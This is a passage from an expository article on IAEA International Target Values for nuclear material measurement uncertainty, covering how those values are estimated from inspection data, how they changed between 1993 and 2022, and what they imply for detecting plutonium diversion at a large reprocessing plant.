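If the three averages had been 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2, with the same scatter within each inspection, their variance would be 0.01. Subtracting 0.016 would leave −0.006, but a variance can't be negative. Negative estimates occur when the systematic error is small compared with the random error, or when there are few inspections. An analyst can replace the negative estimate with zero, but that does not prove the systematic error is zero.

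Even when the systematic variance estimate is positive, it is very uncertain because it comes from only three averages. If the errors are normally distributed, the relative standard deviation of a variance calculated from g averages is √(2/(g − 1)), which is 100% for three inspections and still 26% for thirty. Measuring more drums per visit reduces the random error in each average but does not increase the number of averages.

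Clerical errors can distort the estimates more than chance does. If one turned the first drum's difference from 0.5% into 5%, the random estimate would rise from 0.25% to 1.4%. The analysts therefore have to remove outliers, but removing genuine differences makes the measurements look better than they are. The results also depend on the rule used to identify outliers. In 1977, ESARDA, the European association for safeguards research, decided to have four laboratories analyse the same ten batches of dissolved fuel from a reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe. Some of the statistical results looked inconsistent, partly because the evaluators had applied different outlier criteria to different sets of the data. None of the four evaluation groups did a complete analysis that would have allowed a comparison of methods, because there was no agreed statistical procedure.

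This method misses some errors even when the data are clean. In the example, the operator's values are 0.1% higher than the inspector's on average. If that gap persisted over many inspections, it would point to a lasting bias in one party's measurements, but neither variance would include it. An error that both parties share cancels in the difference between their values. For example, if the inspector calibrates a neutron counter on cans that the operator's laboratory has analysed, a mistake in that analysis shifts both values in the same direction. The grouping can also hide errors. An operator who calibrates once a year has the same systematic error at all four quarterly inspections, so it does not show up as variation between them.

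### Separating the operator from the inspector

The analysis of variance gives only the sum of the operator's and inspector's error variances. A combined random error of 0.25% could come from an operator error of 0.15% and an inspector error of 0.20%, or the reverse, and the differences between their measurements would look the same. Target values apply to specific methods, and the operator and inspector often use different ones, so the IAEA needs to know how much error each contributed.

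If either party measured each item several times, the scatter of the repeats would show that party's random error directly. In an inspection, each party usually measures an item once. The statistician Frank Grubbs published a way round this in 1948. It uses the values themselves and not just their differences. Suppose that operator and inspector measure five cans of plutonium oxide, again with invented results:

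| Can | Operator (g) | Inspector (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,960 | 1,970 |
| 2 | 1,980 | 1,960 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2,030 |
| 4 | 2,020 | 1,990 |
| 5 | 2,040 | 2,050 |

The operator's values have a variance of 1,000 g² and the inspector's 1,500 g². Each variance includes the party's own random error and the real differences between the cans. A fuller can raises both parties' values, while their random errors are independent. The covariance, which measures how much two sets of values rise and fall together, therefore estimates the variance of the true contents. For each can, the analyst multiplies the operator's difference from the operator's average by the inspector's difference from the inspector's average, then adds up the products and divides by 4, which gives 950 g².

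Subtracting it leaves the random errors:

Operator: 1,000 − 950 = 50 g², a standard deviation of 7 g or 0.35%

Inspector: 1,500 − 950 = 550 g², a standard deviation of 23 g or 1.2%

The two variances add up to 600 g², the variance of the five differences (−10, 20, −30, 30 and −10 g). Grubbs' estimator divides this total between the operator and the inspector.

The division is very sensitive to chance. If the inspector's counter had read 2,070 g for the last can instead of 2,050 g, the covariance would be 1,150 g² and the operator's estimated variance would be 1,000 − 1,150 = −150 g². That 20 g change is 1% of the reading, no more than the random target value for such a counter.

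The estimate of 50 g² for the operator is imprecise because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If the variances in the example were the true ones and the errors were normally distributed, estimates of the operator's variance from many sets of five cans would have a standard deviation of √((1,000 × 600 + 50²) / 4) = 388 g², nearly eight times the variance itself. Reducing the standard deviation to 25 g² would take about 965 cans. If all cans held exactly the same amount, 53 would be enough, because the variance of the operator's values would fall from 1,000 to 50 g².

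Real data can also produce a negative estimate for the variance of the true contents. Burr and colleagues give measurements of four drums of uranium oxide powder from each of three inspections. In two of the inspections, the inspector tended to get lower readings for the drums with higher operator declarations, which made the covariance, and therefore the estimated variance, negative.

The systematic errors can be separated in a similar way, by analysing each party's values on their own. For the inspector's values from n items per inspection, Burr and colleagues give the expected variance within inspections and the expected variance between them (n times the variance of the averages). Both formulas contain the real differences between items and the random error. When the analyst subtracts one from the other, these terms cancel and leave

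n × (average content)² × u_I(s)²

The cancellation is exact only on average. If the contents of the cans in the example vary by about 31 g, the average of five cans varies by about 14 g from one inspection to the next because the cans are different. A systematic error of 0.5%, the target for the neutron counter, is 10 g, so it takes many inspections to distinguish that error from the variation between cans.

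For many inspection instruments, how the combined random error is split between operator and inspector hardly matters. If the combined error is 5% and the operator's laboratory error is 0.2%, the inspector's error is √(5² − 0.2²) = 4.996%. The paired measurements give a good estimate of the larger error but a poor estimate of the smaller one, which the IAEA has to keep in mind for laboratory methods, whose target values are about 0.1%.

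*Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) describes two remedies for unstable estimates. One is to constrain Grubbs' estimator. The other is a Bayesian calculation, in which the analyst starts with a range of plausible values for each variance and uses the data to narrow it. The starting range can exclude negative values and reflect what the analyst knows about the relative sizes of the variances, for example that the laboratory is more precise than the portable detector. The estimates then depend partly on this prior knowledge, and they depend on it more when there are fewer pairs.

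### How many pairs and inspections

Burr and colleagues used a simulation to test how much data is needed to estimate the error variances. The simulated stock has 200 items of about 1 kg. The operator's relative standard deviations are 1% for random error and 0.1% for systematic error, and the inspector's are 5% and 0.5%. The inspector wants to estimate the total difference between the operator's and the inspector's values for the whole stock with a standard deviation of about 2.4 kg, which is small enough to give a good chance of detecting 8 kg of missing plutonium. If the true error variances are known, the inspector needs to measure 22 items. But the inspector has only estimates of the variances from earlier inspections, and the simulation showed how much errors in those estimates affect the result.

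With two earlier inspections of two items each, the calculated number of items had a root mean square error of 12.9 relative to the correct value of 22, over 100,000 simulated cases. For the five larger data sets, the error was between 6.3 and 8.0 items. Burr and colleagues conclude that two pairs from each of two inspections are too few. They consider ten pairs from each of three or five inspections feasible with reasonable resources, and a hundred pairs per inspection unrealistic.

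The largest data set, with 100 pairs from each of five inspections, had the smallest error, but it was still 6.3 items. The random variance estimated from 500 pairs has an uncertainty of about 6%, which would change the answer by only one or two items. Nearly all of the remaining error must therefore come from the systematic variance, which the analyst estimates from only five averages. To reduce this error, the IAEA needs records from many visits rather than more measurements per visit, which is why a database covering decades is valuable.

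The precision of the estimate of the inspector's random error also depends on the shape of the error distribution. Burr and colleagues repeated the exercise with three other shapes that had the same standard deviation. The estimates varied about two and a half times as much with a generalised lambda distribution as with a normal distribution. They varied less with a uniform distribution, which has no extreme values, than with a normal distribution.

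Grubbs' original estimator performed poorly in these simulations even when the items' contents varied by only 1%, and did well only when they varied by about 0.01%. Waste is the hardest case for it, because the contents of waste items can vary a great deal. A modified version, which uses relative differences and estimates only the combined variances of the operator and the inspector, did well however much the items varied. Those combined variances are enough to test whether the operator's and the inspector's values agree.

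### The dispute over one uncertainty or two

Participants in the expert meeting on the 2010 edition of the target values had what the IAEA describes as a passionate discussion about whether the tables should contain two figures. Those who objected followed the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), the international standard that most safeguards laboratories had adopted by then.

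A laboratory that follows the GUM writes down the formula for its result, estimates the uncertainty of every input and combines these into the uncertainty of the result. The calculation for the drum of low-enriched powder followed these steps. The laboratory gets one measured value with one total standard deviation, which it multiplies by a coverage factor to get a wider interval. The procedure requires laboratories to identify all their significant sources of error and makes their results transparent and comparable. Some participants in 2010 therefore asked why the target values came in two parts, when a laboratory reports a single uncertainty.

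The IAEA's evaluators answered that they need both the random and systematic parts to work out the error of a material balance, which adds up many results. They also argued that their statistical model suited this purpose and did not contradict the GUM. Bonner and colleagues make a related point, that the GUM does not attempt to estimate the random and systematic variances separately.

Participants at the meeting agreed to add a column, labelled "ITV", with the total of the two components. The tables kept both components, so evaluators lost no information, and laboratories could compare the total with their own figures.

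After the meeting, the two communities began meeting regularly to work out which of their disagreements were only about terminology. Wuester and Norman (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards and GUM-based Measurement Uncertainty Estimation*, did not expect the two approaches to merge, arguing that a laboratory reports a measurement result while an evaluator judges whether an accounting difference is statistically significant. Martin and Krieger (2014), in *The Analysis of Measurement Errors as Outlined in GUM*, compared the underlying formulas for a calibrated instrument and concluded that the IAEA's model already covers calibration errors, which always have a random and a systematic component.

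The discussions led to a joint paper by Alique, Aregbe and colleagues (2022), *Statistical error model-based and GUM-based analysis of measurement uncertainties in nuclear safeguards*, subtitled "a reconciliation". Its 18 authors include IAEA evaluators and people from laboratories on both sides of the Atlantic. The IAEA reports that all parties agreed that the two methods complement each other and serve different purposes, and that the paper demonstrated their mathematical equivalence. The paper also contains a glossary so that readers don't mistake differences in vocabulary for differences in substance.

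The equivalence is easy to see for a sum. Suppose a laboratory measures n equal batches with one calibration. Each result has a total variance of u(r)² + u(s)². The shared calibration also gives every two results a covariance of u(s)². The GUM includes covariances in its rule for combining uncertainties, so the variance of the sum is the n variances plus the covariances, each batch paired with each of the n − 1 others:

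n × (u(r)² + u(s)²) + n(n − 1) × u(s)² = n × u(r)² + n² × u(s)²

Dividing by n² gives u(r)²/n + u(s)², the square of the evaluators' formula for the relative error of a total. The two methods agree as long as the laboratory reports the covariance along with the total. Laboratories that report one uncertainty per result often omit the covariance, so the evaluators' complaint was legitimate even though the mathematics is the same.

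The equivalence covers only how errors add up, so a laboratory's bottom-up estimate for a method may not match the top-down estimate from inspection data.

### When the two estimates disagree

If the bottom-up estimate for an instrument is 0.3% and the pairs give 0.5%, sources missing from the budget contribute √(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.4%, more than all the known sources together. Bonner and colleagues call this missing part "dark uncertainty". They expect it to be large for measurements from outside the container, because inspectors use the detector in plants where conditions change, and because the items are often uneven or differ from those used for calibration.

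For example, Bonner and colleagues put the random error of measuring enrichment through a container wall below 0.5% under good conditions, but the random error observed for one set of uranium oxide drums was larger than expected. The method assumes that the detector has the same view of every item, that the material is uniform and that the container absorbs about as much radiation as the one used for calibration. A drum in a store can violate any of these assumptions.

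An uncertainty budget can also be wrong because the formulas used to calculate it are inaccurate. Instruments that measure items from outside are typically calibrated on only three to ten reference items. In a simulation with five reference items, Bonner and colleagues found that the standard approximate formulas poorly predicted both the bias and the total error of the results. They recommend simulating the whole calibration instead.

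The idea of using the gap as a diagnostic tool predates the dispute. In 1993, an ESARDA workshop on neutron counting welcomed the IAEA's analysis of inspector-operator differences and suggested also exploring other error models. The participants wrote that once these models had proved reliable, analysts could compare errors from historical performance with errors calculated from the measurement process. The IAEA now recommends this comparison, especially for measurements made from outside the container, because it can reveal sources of error that the models leave out.

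A top-down estimate that is smaller than the bottom-up one needs as much explanation as one that is larger. The laboratory may have overstated its uncertainty, or the operator and inspector may share an error that cancels in the differences between their measurements. In the second case the bottom-up estimate is more realistic, so the estimate from inspection data should not always be preferred.

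### Values without enough inspection data

New methods have no paired data yet, and for some materials the database holds too few pairs. In these cases specialists propose a prospective value based on a bottom-up calculation, laboratory experiments or their own judgement, and they have to state which they used.

Specialists based the COMPUCEA values for uranium nitrate solutions on the target values for solids. They raised the systematic part because inspectors must dilute solutions of up to 400 g of uranium per litre, and the random part because weaker solutions give fewer counts. For UF6, they combined a validation study with historical data. The IAEA is preparing prospective values for the empty rows on measuring total mass with gamma rays. It is using Monte Carlo methods, which repeat a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs.

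When an estimate from inspections replaces a prospective value, it will also test the specialists' calculation. If the inspection estimate is much higher, either the model left out a source of error or inspectors are using the method under worse conditions than the specialists assumed.

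## How the values were set and revised, 1979 to today

The IAEA negotiates safeguards agreements with states from a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 55 requires the measurements behind a state's accounting records either to conform to the "latest international standards" or to be "equivalent in quality". This clause addresses plant operators, but the paper in ESARDA's bulletin that introduced the IAEA's 1993 target values argues that it applies equally to inspectors.

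Paragraph 55 gives no figures, and in 1972 there were no relevant international standards for it to refer to. The IAEA defined some later in the 1970s. Experts designated by their governments agreed on the expected balance accuracy (δE), with one figure for each of five types of plant. δE describes how accurately the whole balance should close, so it can't help an operator decide whether to improve the scale or the titration, or help an inspector judge a single laboratory result. The IAEA has never revised these figures.

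### ESARDA's lists, 1979 to 1988

ESARDA's working group on destructive analysis compiled the first list of values for individual methods. The list covered only destructive analysis and appeared in the minutes of the group's meeting in Brussels on 23 and 24 April 1979. The group presented it to the IAEA and to Euratom, which inspects civil nuclear plants for what was then the European Community.

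The working group spent the next four years discussing the values with operators' laboratories and safeguards organisations, then published a revised list. In *1983 Target Values for Uncertainty Components in Fissile Element and Isotope Assay*, De Regge, Deron and colleagues explained what the values meant, what the list left out and how inspectors could use it. They worked at the Belgian nuclear research centre, the IAEA's own laboratory, a European Commission laboratory and NUKEM, a German nuclear fuel company.

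For the 1987 edition, ESARDA worked with two committees of the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management (INMM), a professional association based in the United States. One committee was for chemical laboratories and the other for mass spectrometry. In *1987 Target Values for Uncertainty Components in Fissile Isotope and Element Assay*, Kuhn, De Bievre and colleagues (1987) updated the 1983 values using experience with them. Several of them worked for companies that handled nuclear material, including British Nuclear Fuels and du Pont. The new values were for the "State-of-the-Practice", meaning typical industrial laboratories and real inspections, rather than the "State-of-the-Art", which a laboratory might reach under ideal conditions.

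In the 1988 edition, the same groups added values for the random error from sampling. They could not agree on values for the systematic error, which is hard to observe because repeated samples taken with the same tool share it, and the scatter among them does not reveal it. Finding it requires sampling the same material in an independent way or using material whose content is already known. The 1993 paper in ESARDA's bulletin reports that experiments on industrial sampling had been rare and had estimated only the random error. Most of them tested the chemical analysis more than the sampling.

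### The IAEA's editions of 1993, 2000 and 2010

In 1988 the IAEA's Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI) asked the agency for more specific accountancy standards than δE, according to *「第4回保障措置の統計手法に関する技術会合」参加報告* (原, 加藤 and 髙村, 2021), a Japanese report on an IAEA meeting about statistical methods. The IAEA called a consultants' meeting in June 1991. The consultants decided to start from ESARDA's values and planned to publish an international version in 1992 (Pietri, 1992, *United States Role in the Formulation of the 1992 International Target Values*).

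Publication took until 1993 because the draft first went to expert panels for comment. These included ESARDA's groups on destructive and non-destructive analysis, an INMM committee, a working group of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and a Japanese technical group. Nearly 500 specialists from about 20 countries took part. The IAEA dates the edition to March 1993, but the version in ESARDA's bulletin includes the results of a consultants' meeting held that June.

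The 1993 edition added values for weight and volume, and for non-destructive assay, which had by then become an accepted way to verify accounts. *Some Target Assay Uncertainties for Passive Neutron Coincidence Counting* (Miller, Langner and colleagues, 1990) had already proposed targets for measuring plutonium metal, oxide, mixed oxide, scrap and waste from outside the container. Its figures came partly from users' experience and partly from estimates for techniques still under development. The IAEA's consultants were more cautious and included only values that a typical plant laboratory or inspector could already achieve.

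The consultants used three kinds of evidence. The most complete was the paired data from inspections, but these miss errors that the operator and the inspector share. The second was exercises in which many laboratories measure the same well-characterised material. These can reveal a shared error because the correct value is known, but they rarely used real plant material under industrial conditions, and the results often came out late. The third was studies that estimate a method's error from the individual steps of the measurement. According to the paper in ESARDA's bulletin, laboratories' reports on their own new methods had too often been overoptimistic.

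The values mattered more in 1993 because plants were growing. La Hague, the French reprocessing site, was expected to quadruple its throughput, and the Belgonucléaire fuel plant at Dessel in Belgium was expected to triple its throughput. According to ESARDA, the 1993 values also reflect a 2- to 2.5-fold improvement in laboratories' accuracy when analysing uranium products and spent fuel solutions.

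The 1993 tables were organised by material rather than by method, and many rows gave a single total for a chain of measurements. For example, the table gave 0.25/0.2% for the mass of uranium-235 in low-enriched UF6 that a plant weighs on a load cell, analyses by gravimetry and measures in a mass spectrometer. The 2022 tables list most steps separately, and users combine the values as in the earlier drum example.

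Experts reviewed the values again in 2000 to account for experience with the 1993 edition and progress in measurement. The result, *International Target Values 2000 for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2001), appeared as an IAEA technical report and in ESARDA's and INMM's journals. According to 原 and colleagues, the parties agreed in 2000 to review the values about every ten years.

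The next edition came out in 2010, shortly after Mayer, Aregbe and colleagues (2009) suggested how to revise the 2000 values. The consultants who met to prepare it disagreed over whether to publish one figure or two, then added the column for the total uncertainty. The 2000 and 2010 editions each extended the range of methods and materials, and the IAEA derived their values as it had in 1993, mainly from inspection data (Norman, Binner and Balsley, *International target values(ITV) 2020*, 2019).

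### What changed between 1993 and 2022

The table below compares the IAEA's first edition with its latest. It leaves out ESARDA's lists and the editions of 2000 and 2010, so it shows how much a value changed but not which revision changed it. Each entry gives the random and systematic parts of the uncertainty in percent, written as u(r)/u(s).

| Measurement | 1993 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
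| Electronic balance | 0.05/0.05 | 0.02/0.02 | Tighter |
| Volume of the input tank, reprocessing plant | 0.3/0.2 | 0.3/0.2 (older plants), 0.05/0.1 (new large plants) | Same for older plants |
| Sampling of dissolved spent fuel | 0.3/no value | 0.3/0.2 | Systematic part added |
| Titration of uranium | 0.1/0.1 | 0.1/0.1 | Same |
| Isotope dilution, spent fuel | 0.2/0.2 | 0.2/0.2 (undiluted), 0.3/0.3 (diluted) | Same or looser |
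| Hybrid K-edge, plutonium in spent fuel | 0.6/0.3 | 0.8/0.5 | Looser |
| Mass spectrometry, low-enriched uranium | 0.2/0.2 | 0.1/0.1 | Twice as tight |
| Sodium iodide detector, low-enriched UF6 cylinder | 5/2 | 5/2 | Same |
| Portable germanium detector, low-enriched UF6 cylinder | 3/2 | 5/2 (2.5/1 if electrically cooled) | Looser, except for the cooled type |
| Neutron counter, plutonium oxide can | 1/0.5 | 1/0.5 | Same |

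Isotopic analysis of low-enriched uranium improved the most among the laboratory methods. Three of the four plutonium isotope ratios have the same values in both editions. The 1993 edition recorded large gains in chemical analysis, but the values for titration have not changed since then.

A looser value doesn't necessarily mean that laboratories became worse. The total hybrid K-edge value for plutonium rose from 0.67% in 1993 to 0.94% in 2022, even though the 1993 value assumed one hour of counting and the 2022 value allows 50 minutes to two and a half hours. Years of routine use may have exposed errors that early evaluations of this fairly new method had missed. The conditions of use can also differ. The 1993 values for measuring the enrichment of oxide powder with a gamma detector assumed very good calibration materials and a small error in correcting for the container wall. The value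 for a sodium iodide detector has since risen from 2.5/1.5% to 3/2%.

For highly enriched uranium, the 2022 mass spectrometry value is stricter than the 1993 value, even though the figure rose from 0.02/0.02% to 0.05/0.05%. The 1993 figure is for the share of uranium-235 in the uranium, while the 2022 figure is for the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. In material with 93% uranium-235, an error of 0.05% in the ratio changes the share by only about 0.07 × 0.05 = 0.0035%, because almost all the atoms are uranium-235 whatever the exact ratio.

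New entries can also raise the total error when no measurement has changed. The amount of plutonium in a tank of dissolved spent fuel depends on the volume, the sample and the concentration. With isotope dilution for the concentration, the 1993 values combine to:

u(r) = √(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.47%

u(s) = √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28%

For an older plant, the 2022 values give the same random part, but the systematic part now includes sampling:

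u(s) = √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.35%

If the systematic errors stay the same all year, the calculated error on 1,000 kg of plutonium rises from the 1993 figure of 2.8 kg to 3.5 kg. The plant's measurements are no worse than before, but the 1993 figure left out an error that already existed. In a new plant with a better tank, the systematic part is √(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.30%, or 3.0 kg, which is still more than the 1993 figure.

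### The 2020 project

The next revision was due in 2020. Norman and colleagues wanted ideas from a wider group than normally took part in updates, and the IAEA presented the project at meetings in Italy, Japan, the United States and France in 2019 and early 2020. It set up 12 sub-groups of specialists. Eight covered non-destructive assay and the measurement of weight and volume. The other four covered destructive analysis, one of them for experts in eastern time zones. The leaders came from laboratories in the United States, Brazil and the European Commission, Canada's nuclear regulator, a private company and the IAEA.

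Each sub-group reviewed the IAEA's initial estimates from paired data and checked the 2010 tables for obsolete or missing entries. At a minimum, the IAEA wanted updated values for the existing methods wherever it had enough data. It also hoped to add prospective values for new methods and more detailed entries, for example for different concentrations or analysis software.

Japan began its preparations in 2018. The country's Nuclear Material Control Center, where 原 and colleagues work, set up a working group to estimate errors from Japanese inspection data and compare them with the 2010 values. The center also asked domestic plants for their views and looked for methods in use that were missing from the tables. It presented its proposals at an online IAEA meeting in November 2020. Participants asked how it had decided whether a value needed changing, where the data came from and how it had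 analysed them. One participant said that no other country had contributed such data.

The sub-groups presented their reports at an online consultants' meeting from 31 May to 17 June 2021. The project received funding and experts from the European Commission and eleven states (Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, South Korea and the United States). In 1993, the consultants had hoped that the next revision would involve more experts from eastern Europe, South America, Asia and Africa. The 2020 project had participants from the first three regions, but no African country was among the supporting states.

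The new tables, dated September 2022, are Revision 1.1 of the 2010 report. The main addition is the prospective values, which make up the whole table for measuring uranium and thorium concentration from gamma rays and X-rays. For most of the values in that table, the IAEA notes whether the estimate is top-down, bottom-up or both.

The 2022 text is incomplete. Besides the empty rows described earlier, the values for measuring volume and density while calibrating an accountability tank are still under review. The IAEA appointed a coordinator for non-destructive assay of spent fuel, but the report has no table for it. The November 2020 meeting had recommended values for three new areas: uranium concentration by non-destructive methods, minor isotopes, and the Cristallini method, which collects UF6 on alumina pellets so that laboratories do not have to ship it as UF6. The report has a table for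 uranium concentration but none for the minor isotopes of uranium. A footnote proposes a value of 0.038% for the Cristallini method, based on only 16 pairs of samples.

### Continuous review

At the November 2020 meeting, the IAEA also proposed to stop waiting ten years between revisions. The 2021 consultants' meeting took up the idea, and *International Target Values* (Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues, 2024) describes the new process. The IAEA can now change a value or add a method whenever needed. A network of more than 100 experts supports the work through a website, which the IAEA has been developing so that plant operators, inspectors and laboratories can also see the tables.

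This should help most with the prospective values. Under the old schedule, a provisional figure from 2022 might have stayed in the tables until the 2030s even if enough inspection data had arrived much earlier. The experts can also correct a value that turns out to be too optimistic while plants are still buying the instrument. No table is publicly known to have changed since September 2022, so it isn't yet clear how quickly the new process will work.

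Frequent changes also make it harder to track performance over time. The earlier editions carried a year in their titles because the quality of measurements changes. A laboratory that compares its results with the target values over ten years needs to know which values applied when. If the IAEA changes individual values at any time, it has to date each change so that laboratories can tell whether they have improved or the target values have changed.

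### Are the values binding?

The IAEA has consistently said that the target values are not rules. The 1993 edition states that they are not meant for licensing or other regulatory purposes, and the 2022 edition calls them a motivating goal. 原 and colleagues place them between the state of the practice and the state of the art, as realistic goals that take reasonable effort to reach. But according to Mayer and colleagues, safeguards authorities have also used them as a "reasonable (minimum) requirement", while laboratories treat them as something to strive for.

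Under the 1993 edition, inspectors testing whether a particular difference between operator and inspector is suspicious should use performance values, not the target values. Performance values are the errors that the IAEA has actually observed for similar material and methods. Suppose a plant's results differ from the inspector's with a standard deviation of 0.4%, but the inspector assumes a target of 0.2%. An alarm limit of three standard deviations would then be set at 0.6%, which is only 1.5 times the real standard deviation, and about 13% of honest results would set off an alarm.

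If the IAEA judged a plant only by performance values, which reflect the plant's own record, an operator who measured badly on purpose would get a wider margin in which to hide a loss. The paper in ESARDA's bulletin therefore argues that target values will always be needed as an agreed measure of what current technology can do at reasonable cost. Target values give inspectors a reason to question a plant whose errors are much larger than those of similar plants, even when its books appear to balance.

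Once paragraph 55 is part of a state's agreement, it obliges the state to match the latest international standards. The target values are a natural candidate for these standards. SAGSI's 1988 request and the 1991 consultants' meeting were about international standards of measurement, and an ISO working group endorsed the 1993 values. The 2022 edition quotes paragraph 55 just after saying that safeguards need a commonly agreed reference for the quality of measurements. The word "latest" also fits the target values, which experts revise, better than it fits δE.

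The case against this reading is stronger. Both the 1993 and 2022 editions say the values are not regulatory requirements, which would make little sense if missing one breached an agreement. Also, paragraph 55 concerns the whole system of measurements, while a target value applies to a single determination by one method. A plant might miss the target for titration but make up for it with better sampling, so its system as a whole could still be "equivalent in quality".

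δE is closer to a binding limit. The IAEA says that δE can still serve as a limiting criterion for a whole material balance area, although it reflects what operators could achieve several decades ago. In 1993, an uncertainty larger than these older standards allowed was one of the findings that led safeguards authorities to investigate further. A plant with modern equipment could therefore satisfy δE while falling well short of the target values, and it would be hard to argue that it had violated paragraph 55.

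Making the target values binding would close this gap, but it might also weaken them. Plant laboratories supply part of the data and help set the values. If failing to meet a value could put their state in breach of an agreement, the laboratories would have a reason to argue for looser values and to be less open about their errors.

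## What the target values imply for detecting a diversion

A target value describes a single measurement, so to judge a whole balance an inspector also needs a formula for combining the errors, a rule for deciding when MUF is too large, and an amount of missing material to look for. With these, the inspector can calculate how much plutonium could leave a large plant without setting off an alarm, even if every measurement met its target.

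### From single measurements to the balance

Analysts first sort the material into strata, which are groups of similar items or batches that the operator measures in the same way. Random and systematic errors then enter the variance of MUF separately:

σMUF² = Σ M² × u(r)² / n + Σ A² × u(s)²

Here σMUF is the standard deviation of MUF. The first sum runs over the strata, where M is the total amount in a stratum and n is the number of equal batches in it. The second sum runs over the calibrations, where A is the net amount measured under one calibration. Opening stock and receipts count as positive in A, and shipments and closing stock as negative.

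The signs account for the cancellation described earlier, when one calibration covers both receipts and shipments.

### A large reprocessing plant

Suppose a plant about the size of Japan's Rokkasho plant receives 8,000 kg of plutonium a year in 200 batches of dissolved spent fuel, each containing 40 kg of plutonium, and ships all of it as plutonium oxide in 200 equal lots. Lyman (2005) notes in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that one significant quantity (8 kg) is about 0.1% of the plutonium that Rokkasho would process in a year.

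The IAEA's 2022 values for the steps, in percent, are:

| Step | u(r) | u(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Input: volume, new accountability tank | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Input: sampling | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Input: isotope dilution in a hot cell, undiluted | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Input, combined | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Product: weighing | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Product: sampling | 0.1 | no value yet |
| Product: coulometry | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Product, combined | 0.14 | 0.10 |

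If the systematic errors stay the same all year, they come to 0.30% of 8,000 kg, or 24 kg, on the input and about 8 kg on the product. The random error of one input batch is 0.36% of 40 kg, or 0.15 kg. Over 200 batches this grows to √200 × 0.15 = 2.1 kg. The random error on the product adds 0.8 kg. The total is

σMUF = √(24² + 8.2² + 2.1² + 0.8²) = 25.4 kg

This is 0.32% of the throughput. Without any random error, it would still be 25.3 kg.

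σMUF depends heavily on how the laboratory measures the input. It would be about 34 kg in an older plant whose laboratory dilutes its samples, and about 45 kg if the new plant relied on the faster hybrid K-edge instrument for its plutonium concentrations.

### Testing the balance

The test starts by assuming that nothing is missing. If the measurement errors are normally distributed, MUF then scatters around zero with standard deviation σMUF and exceeds 1.645 × σMUF only 5% of the time. An inspector who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate therefore sets the alarm at 1.645 × 25.4 = 42 kg.

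If L kilograms are missing, MUF scatters around L instead of zero. The chance of an alarm is

Φ(L / σMUF − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a loss of 8 kg, this is Φ(0.31 − 1.645), or 9%. An honest year sets off the alarm 5% of the time, so the loss of a significant quantity raises the chance by only four percentage points. For a 95% chance of detection, L has to be 3.29 × σMUF, which is 84 kg, or more than ten significant quantities.

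A 5% false-alarm rate is fairly lenient. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives 1% as an example and says that evaluators typically set limits at two or three standard deviations on either side of zero. At a 1% rate, the chance of detecting the 8 kg loss falls to 2%.

Lyman argues for moving in the other direction. In the 1970s the IAEA's advisory group, SAGSI, set guidelines of 90% to 95% detection with 5% false alarms. He thinks these became too weak after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the IAEA could accept more false alarms, as people now do at airports. This would help a plant whose σMUF is around 3 or 4 kg, but it does little for one whose σMUF is 25 kg. To detect an 8 kg loss half the time at the second plant, the inspector would have to set the alarm threshold at 8 kg, which would cause false alarms in 38% of years without a diversion. Detecting the loss 95% of the time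 would raise that figure to 91%.

### Shorter balances and fresh calibrations

An obvious remedy is to close the balance more often. In one month the plant processes about 667 kg of plutonium, so the systematic error is 2.0 kg on the input and 0.7 kg on the product. Including the random errors, σMUF is 2.2 kg. If someone takes 8 kg within that month, the test detects it 98% of the time.

Twelve tests a year also give twelve chances of a false alarm. If the monthly errors are independent, 46% of years without a diversion will have at least one. Bringing this back to 5% requires raising the monthly limit from 3.6 kg to 5.8 kg, which lowers the chance of detecting the 8 kg loss to 84%.

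Monthly balances are much less effective against a diverter who takes 0.67 kg every month, which also adds up to 8 kg in a year. Each monthly test has only a 9% chance of detecting this loss. If the systematic errors persist all year, adding up the twelve balances doesn't help, because the sum is the annual balance, which has a σMUF of 25.4 kg. Looking for a change from month to month doesn't help either, because a steady loss of 0.67 kg out of 667 kg looks exactly like a tank that always reads 0.1% high, and 0.1% is the target value for the systematic error of the tank's volume.

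Recalibrating during the year makes more difference to a slow loss, because independent calibration errors partly cancel:

| Systematic errors last for | σMUF for the year (kg) | Chance of detecting 8 kg lost over the year | Loss detected 95% of the time (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole year | 25.4 | 9% | 84 |
| Three months | 12.9 | 15% | 42 |
| One month | 7.6 | 27% | 25 |
| One batch | 2.8 | 88% | 9.4 |

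The last row is a theoretical limit, since no plant could recalibrate everything for every batch. Even at that limit, the test would have slightly less than a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg.

Recalibration doesn't renew every systematic error. The 0.2% for input sampling comes from evaporation in the sampling line's airlift. If that error persists all year while the plant renews all the others monthly, σMUF is 17 kg, and the test detects an 8 kg loss 12% of the time instead of 27%. To do better, the plant would have to measure the evaporation and correct for it.

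### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out the opening and closing inventories. This matters little for an annual balance if the operator empties the process equipment first. For monthly balances, the plant usually has to keep running, so the staff must estimate what is in the tanks and pipes. Suppose 100 kg of plutonium is in process and they can measure it to 3%. The two inventories then add an error of √2 × 3 = 4.2 kg, and the monthly σMUF rises from 2.2 kg to 4.8 kg. The chance of detecting 8 kg taken in one month falls from 98% to 51%. The same inventory error would raise the annual σMUF by less than half a kilogram.

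Safeguards specialists call this kind of frequent balance near-real-time accountancy. According to the *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure*, an international group began in December 1980 to study its capabilities and limits for large reprocessing plants. The report recommended that development concentrate on demonstrating the method under routine operating conditions.

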